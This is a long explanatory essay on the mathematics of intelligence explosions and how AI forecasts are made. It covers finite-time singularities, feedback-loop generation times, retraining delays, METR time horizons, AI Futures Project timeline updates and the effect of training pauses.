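We still couldn't use chip trends to predict when AI will be able to do a researcher's job. But those trends would largely determine how fast progress could go afterwards, and a forecaster who ignored them would greatly overestimate the acceleration.

Hardware might not keep to its old trend either. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two further feedback loops, in which AI raises economic output that pays for more compute, and AI researchers help design more efficient chips. The first can begin within a single company, which can spend the revenue from better models on more computers. But companies would still have to manufacture the chips and build data centres to house them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects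 in the first three months of 2026.

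## Can the feedback loop turn fast enough for growth without limit?

Suppose AI researchers improve faster than research gets harder, and a shortage of computers doesn't hold them back. Progress would then keep accelerating, but the singularity still might not have a date, because growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every moment. A finite-time singularity requires the feedback loop to go round infinitely many times before some date, and each round takes time.

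### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest feedback that still produces an infinity. He began with the equation that Sandberg later reviewed, in which the growth rate of the level of technology, x, is proportional to a power of x. If x starts out growing at a rate of one doubling every two years, it becomes infinite after about 290 years even with an exponent of 1.01. The infinity disappears only when the exponent falls to exactly 1, which makes growth exponential.

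Moravec then tried something between the two:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

If x starts at 1, the solution is x = e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. This curve overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. After n doublings, the percentage growth rate of x is about 1 + 0.69n times its starting value, so the time per doubling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. If the factor 1 + log x is squared, the time per doubling shrinks roughly as 1/n², the total time is finite, and x again reaches infinity at a finite date. Between these two cases, Moravec also found triple and quadruple exponentials, which grow successively faster but always stay finite.

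Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said an exponent above 1 was hard to justify theoretically, but he could justify a logarithm. For example, doubling the number of internet users less than doubles the internet's value to each user. If that value grows with the logarithm of the number of users, the total value to n users is n × log n. The better-known formula for a network's value, n², would give an infinity.

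The same reasoning could apply to AI researchers. If each learns a little from all the others, so that each one's output grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, their total output has Kurzweil's form. But any loss from duplicated work or from ideas getting harder to find could make total output grow more slowly than that.

Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That is a good reason to expect the hyperbolic model to fail at some point, but the double exponential fails for the same reason. According to Sandberg, a one-kilogram system a metre in size can physically hold at most about 10^43 bits of information. A double exponential that starts at one bit, with an initial growth rate of one doubling every two years, passes that limit after just over 13 years.

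Kurzweil had earlier derived a double exponential from a different model, in which knowledge grows in proportion to itself multiplied by the available computing resources, and those resources grow exponentially at a fixed rate. Sandberg asks why the resources wouldn't grow faster as knowledge accumulates. Any such feedback would give the model a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil avoids this by keeping the hardware trend fixed, the assumption Yudkowsky had questioned.

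Early measurements would hardly help to choose between the curves. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first grow at a rate of one doubling every two years.

| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.4 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 2.2 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| 2.6 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |

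Halfway to the point where it becomes infinite, the hyperbolic curve is less than 5% above the double exponential. Real data on AI progress are far too imprecise to show a difference that small.

Even telling acceleration from steady growth takes a long time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled improvements that arrive at random, using the growth equation and central estimates of Chan and colleagues. Their ideal observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and has to decide only between steady progress and one known rate of acceleration. If each improvement doubles the technology, the observer needs eight or nine of them to decide with about a 5% chance of error. By then, only about a tenth of the time originally expected before the model reaches infinity is left.

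Uncertainty about r, the returns to research effort, makes the date even less certain. Li and colleagues spread r from about 0.7 to 2.1 and kept only the cases above 1, in which their model always reaches infinity. Half of those cases get there within about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. The average waiting time is infinite, even though every case ends in a singularity, because values of r barely above 1 put the date extremely far off.

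### Improvement comes in rounds

All these equations assume that an improvement starts to speed up research as soon as someone makes it. In practice, a better training method helps only once a laboratory has used it to train a model, and a better chip helps only once a factory has made it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round of this feedback loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

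The delay between rounds of feedback matters little when it is short. If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. But rounds of AI research can last months or years.

If improvements arrive in rounds of fixed length, a technology's level stays finite however strong the feedback is. Suppose the level, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If the gain arrives in yearly rounds instead, each round adds A² to A, which goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. A stays finite because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit before any date.

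An infinity therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord writes T_n for the length of round n and ΔA_n for the gain it brings, and proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if:

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... is finite, and ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + ... is infinite

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Yudkowsky's halving series meets both conditions, since its rounds take four years in total and each one doubles the speed of the computers. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

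Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. In both, A starts at 1. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A.

| | Rounds of 1/n years, A multiplied by 2^A | Rounds of 1/n^1.01 years, 1/n added to A |
|---|---|---|
| A after four rounds (2.1 years) | more than 10^619 | 3.1 |
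| Time for a million rounds | 14.4 years | 13.5 years |
| Time for infinitely many rounds | infinite | 100.6 years |
| Finite-time singularity | no | yes |

The process that never reaches infinity passes 10^619 in about two years, while the one that does has grown only to about 15 after its first million rounds. Ord concludes that singularities depend almost entirely on how fast the rounds shorten. The example also shows that whether a process reaches infinity has little to do with how fast it grows, so anyone living through these two would care far more about the one without a singularity.

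Li and colleagues reached a similar result for continuous progress with a delay. They assumed that the AI systems doing research at any moment are those that existed D months earlier, because deployment takes that long. However small D is, progress then stays finite at every date, for every value of r. During any period of D months, the AI workforce's output depends only on technology that existed when the period began, so it can add only a finite amount of progress.

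Growth is still very fast with a delay. If the delay is three months and r is about 1.4, the logarithm of the technology's level eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A technology that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold improvement 6.4 months after that. The proof doesn't cover a loop that also has some instantaneous feedback, so the result depends on whether any real improvement takes effect at once and can continue without limit.

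### How long real rounds take

According to Ord, a round of AI research can take seconds if it redesigns the software around a model, months if it improves the model's training, and decades if it develops a successor to today's most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

| Round | Present length | What sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the software around a model | seconds, plus testing | the time the test tasks take |
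| Updating a model already in use | about five hours | collecting and checking new data |
| Training a new model from scratch | about three months | training steps that must follow one another |
| Designing a new generation of chips | one to two years between generations | making and testing physical chips |
| Building a chip factory | three years or more | construction and installing machines |
| Developing a new lithography method | decades | inventing and perfecting new machines |

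The shortest rounds of the feedback loop already happen without human researchers. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites the program running it, including its instructions, its tools and the way it handles long texts. The agent also leaves notes for the next round, but the underlying model stays the same. Because the agent has to try each version on real tasks, a useful round takes much longer than writing the change.

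The feedback loop can probably go only so far if the underlying model doesn't change. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that an agent runs into diminishing returns if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. The agent can enlarge that set for a while by rewriting its own tools, but it eventually reaches a ceiling. The evidence so far is weak. In 401 software development sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next, but programmers showed the same pattern before they had AI tools.

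Updating the model itself has broader effects. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes how the coding company trains its Composer model on real users' responses, producing a new version every five hours. Faster computers could shorten the training, but they can't make users respond sooner. Other AI systems could take the users' place, but these simulated users would introduce errors of their own.

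Training from scratch could also get much shorter. A laboratory can train an equally good model in less time by using more chips at once or a more efficient method. But training adjusts a model in a long sequence of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so extra chips eventually stop helping.

Hardware rounds involve more physical work. Nvidia announced its Hopper chips in 2022 and its Blackwell chips in 2024, but each generation takes longer to design than the gap between them, so engineers work on several at once. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Extreme ultraviolet lithography went from early experiments in the 1980s to mass-produced chips in 2019. AI designers and robots could cut all of these times substantially, perhaps by a large factor for thinking and waiting for approval, but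 they would still have to build, move and test things.

Rounds short enough for growth to become infinite therefore run out of gains, and those that bring lasting gains can't shrink towards zero. Combining the two kinds of round doesn't help. A laboratory could redesign the software around a model thousands of times between training runs, but if each model allows only a limited improvement, the next large gain has to wait for the next model. Ord therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default outcome of a strong feedback loop, though he doesn't prove that rounds have any particular minimum length.

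### Would retraining stop the acceleration?

Some critics doubted that a software intelligence explosion could happen, because training a model takes three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

In the simple version of the argument, which uses Forethought's central estimates, software has to double about five times before research proceeds twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a laboratory must also halve the training time. It can do that by using one further doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater when feedback is very strong. If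 one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

A more concrete model gave much longer delays. It starts when a laboratory has just spent 100 days training the first system that can automate AI research. At that point, software is doubling roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. The laboratory then divides its training computers between research and continual retraining. The figures are the months until the model reaches infinity.

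| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long with a 100-day first run and about twice as long with a 30-day one. The two approaches give different results because in the simple argument laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, whereas in the concrete model automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take months. AI has taken over research tasks gradually, which makes the smaller delay more likely, but only if laboratories use their efficiency gains to shorten training. So far they have mostly used those gains to train better models.

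Forethought left out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model, and these could make the process faster. The research and training steps can also overlap. However, both calculations allow training time to shrink without limit. If runs can't get shorter than, say, two weeks, growth will accelerate much as calculated until training time gets close to that limit, but it won't become infinite.

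### From acceleration to a plateau

A minimum generation time also limits how much extra researchers can help. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the boost that each improvement gives to later research with the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio of the two is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More computers or staff make it grow faster, but only up to a limit:

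fastest growth rate of the effect = ln(ratio) ÷ length of the cycle

With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can double at most once every six months, even with unlimited staff. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback raises the limit. Burtsev adds that the ratio will fall below 1 if research gets hard enough, which would end the acceleration until a new approach made discoveries easier.

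Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on the technology to sketch how an intelligence explosion might unfold. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential at the familiar pace. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time is close to its minimum, progress becomes exponential again, but at a faster rate than before. Finally, it levels off as the technology approaches its ceiling.

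The middle of this sequence depends on every round multiplying the technology by about the same factor. If the factor grew in later rounds, growth would stay faster than exponential even with rounds of fixed length, as in the model with a three-month delay. If the factor shrank, growth would slow down sooner. In any of these cases, a hyperbola fitted to the period of acceleration would reach infinity on a date when nothing in particular happens.

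Measurements during the acceleration wouldn't reveal the mistake. Ord describes an AI system whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite, even though its early growth looks like the start of a hyperbola. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole future course, so no finite stretch of data can settle the question. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, since these show how much further the rounds could shrink.

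The new exponential could be extremely steep. If rounds shortened to three months and no further, and each one made software ten times as efficient, software would become 10,000 times as efficient every year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after full automation before it reached effective limits. At this illustrative pace, reaching those limits would take between 18 months and four years. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers enough to be dangerous.

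### Physical limits and measures that reach infinity

Physics limits computing hardware as well. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns ever more matter into computers of the same quality. The inward explosion stops at "computronium", the best computer that the laws of physics allow per unit of matter, and the outward one stops when no more matter is within reach. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. As Sandberg points out, even exponential growth in resources must therefore end.

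Progress may well stop long before it reaches those limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data about things nobody has written down. An intelligence explosion that ended at one of these could still produce AI that far surpasses human researchers, though it would not be a perfect reasoner.

Some measures of AI could really become infinite. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system's success rate rises to 100%, that time becomes infinite, although nothing remarkable has happened. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete behaves somewhat like this. If it became infinite, a system could do the kind of tasks in the test perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Ord compares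 such cases to the edge of a black hole, where early equations contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

Hutter makes the same point with chess. Because perfect play exists, we can score a program from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If its score rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − score) goes to infinity, but the program has only become perfect at chess. Hutter suspects that intelligence in general may also have an upper bound, but he thinks it unlikely that people are already close to it.

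### Who would notice the speed-up?

Suppose a society of software minds lives in a simulated world, and faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally. Hutter points out that the inhabitants couldn't detect the change, because their clocks, conversations and experiments would keep the same pace relative to their thoughts. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down and eventually stop. With hyperbolic growth, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time for us, so they would never reach the singularity even though it would have a date on our calendar.

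People outside a simulated society would see it speed up until they could no longer follow it. They might record its activity and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter concludes that neither the people outside nor those inside would necessarily see an explosion of intelligence, even if computing speed grew without limit.

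AI researchers who build chips and train models would be in a different position, because part of their world would not speed up. Hutter expects that if a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it will become more reflective but worse informed, because new information will arrive more slowly relative to its thinking, leaving it more time to consider each piece.

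## What do present forecasts use instead of a hardware date?

In 2025 and 2026, forecasters have mostly asked when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI will improve after that. Few now ask when a computer will match the brain. They still include computing power in their calculations, but only as one of several things that make AI more capable.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. In December 2025 the group published a simulation of the same sequence, with ranges of possible inputs instead of a single story. It dates three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

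- An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

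The main quantity in the simulation is effective compute, meaning the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which stood at 161 in August 2026 and was rising by 15 points a year. As AI becomes more capable, it does more of the coding, and later more of the work that depends on research taste, such as choosing which experiments to run. Software then improves faster, which makes effective compute grow faster, a feedback loop that hardware forecasts left out.

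Someone still has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version of the model based that amount on METR's time horizons.

### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do its test tasks as quickly as they can, and measures each task's difficulty by their average time. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

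A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do half of everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also start each task without background, as a new hire would, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

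METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth per year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

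Forecasting even one year of this curve is hard. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this seemed much too low by early March, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But METR had so few long tasks that the 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

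AI research also includes work that computers can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a forecaster who extends the 27-hour curve is projecting from the part of research where AI is strongest.

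### Does extrapolating this curve repeat the old mistake?

An exponential curve of time horizons has no special point either, so the forecaster has to choose a target. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and uses the same formula as the hardware forecasts.

| Target, in human working time | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
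| one month (167 hours) | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| one year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| ten years (20,000 hours) | autumn 2029 | mid-2032 |

At the present pace, making the target task length ten times longer delays the forecast date by only a year. As with hardware, the fact that the date changes so little is not evidence that the target is meaningful. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, and the AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough.

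The time-horizon curve is still an improvement on the hardware curve, because a model with a long time horizon has at least completed difficult programming tasks, while a computer that performs 10^17 operations per second can still be useless for research. The weak point is now the inference from performance on test tasks to performance in real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

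If the gap were a constant factor of 33, or about five doublings, and also applied at a 50% success rate, it would move the dates in the middle column by only a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which means horizons for real work are doubling more slowly than horizons on tests.

Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential curve fit its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. But perhaps each doubling of the horizon gets easier, because an AI that can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. If each doubling takes, say, 10% less progress than the last, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute, so the curve itself implies a date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this assumption alone can move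 the arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2049.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any chart of AI capability can settle such questions, because capability has no unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

The AI Futures Project came to share some of these doubts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters guess. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The other method, which the forecasters weight most heavily, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

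An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1:

date = now + D × log2((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

This forecast applies the hardware formula to a different quantity, how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the speedup's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

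| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

A target for uplift is easier to justify than one for time horizon, because uplift measures the effect that the forecast is about. But present uplift is much harder to measure than a computer's speed. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x in a survey, while Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR trial, is 1.04x. If the forecast started from 1.04x, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2030.

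Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the simulation's forecast was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to account for factors left out of the model.

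### When compute grows more slowly

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected takeoff to come later, because they thought growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers would slow. By August, their group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

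Slower compute growth would delay AI milestones. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better software also makes it three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth then fell to twofold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and every milestone would take about 50% longer to reach. One that was ten years away would take fifteen. The true delay would be longer, since researchers would also have less compute for experiments.

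A slowdown in hardware hardly affects a forecast for next year but greatly affects one for the 2030s. The AI Futures Project gave slower growth in compute and labour as one reason its range of possible dates extends so late. If AI hasn't automated research by the time spending on chips levels off, it might not do so for a long time.

It can also be hard to predict when growth will slow. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. In November, time horizons were still growing tenfold a year.

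### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both later and earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 at the start of 2026, partly because the group corrected errors in its model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed them only slightly.

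In November the group revised its forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. Kokotajlo had also put only a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

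Several simple methods support the new dates. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, it reaches the level of the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. None of these calculations includes any further acceleration from automation.

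The group also kept only the runs of its full simulation in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had given such runs a very low probability and the group could not establish why it had been wrong. If the speed-up had a cause that the model leaves out, the runs that happen to match it may still be wrong about what comes next.

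METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments probably contributed. If so, some of what looks like AI speeding up research is the effect of buying more computers.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to quickly reach a further milestone, TED-AI. Many people who forecast later dates think AI would first need data from fields outside AI research, which companies can't collect any faster by thinking faster. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this point. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the report as strong evidence that automation is close but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

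### Why surveys give dates decades later

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming this happens this century.

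Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several different events that people mean when they talk about timelines, from the arrival of a system with certain abilities to the point where humans can no longer change the outcome. The forecasts below are also for different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 |
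| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% in 2027 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | the same | 2050 |

A forecaster could accept both the first and last rows by believing that AI will soon automate AI research but take two decades to master every profession. The occupation standard is strict, since a single profession that is hard to automate can delay it. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI, which is at least as demanding as the occupation standard, a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether automated researchers could quickly solve the remaining problems.

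The experts answered the polls half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led some forecasters to shift their dates by more than a year within days. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if developers went as fast as they technically could, so its dates leave out regulation and deliberate delay.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of shorter-term predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and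 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

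This record is a good reason to distrust 2047 and 2050, but it doesn't show what the right dates are. Most of the failed predictions were about benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who expects AI to master tests long before it can do every job could accept all of Todd's results and still keep a late date for the occupations question.

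Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes his forecasting errors to not knowing whether the faster trend would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Anyone forecasting from METR's November data faces the same choice, with an even steeper trend and less time to see whether it lasts.

### What a six-week delay changes

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long main training run before later refinements) by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

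The delay is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI systems keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the later training run can use them. In the model, progress depends almost entirely on the pace of research, so the timing of a single large run matters little.

Amodei also proposed that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period slows the feedback loop itself, so it has a much larger effect in the model:

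| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of AI. It stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

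These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they can't show that a pause in training would cause so little delay in practice. If progress depends on what researchers learn from the largest training runs, as some of the evidence on experiments suggests, a six-week pause could delay progress by nearly six weeks.
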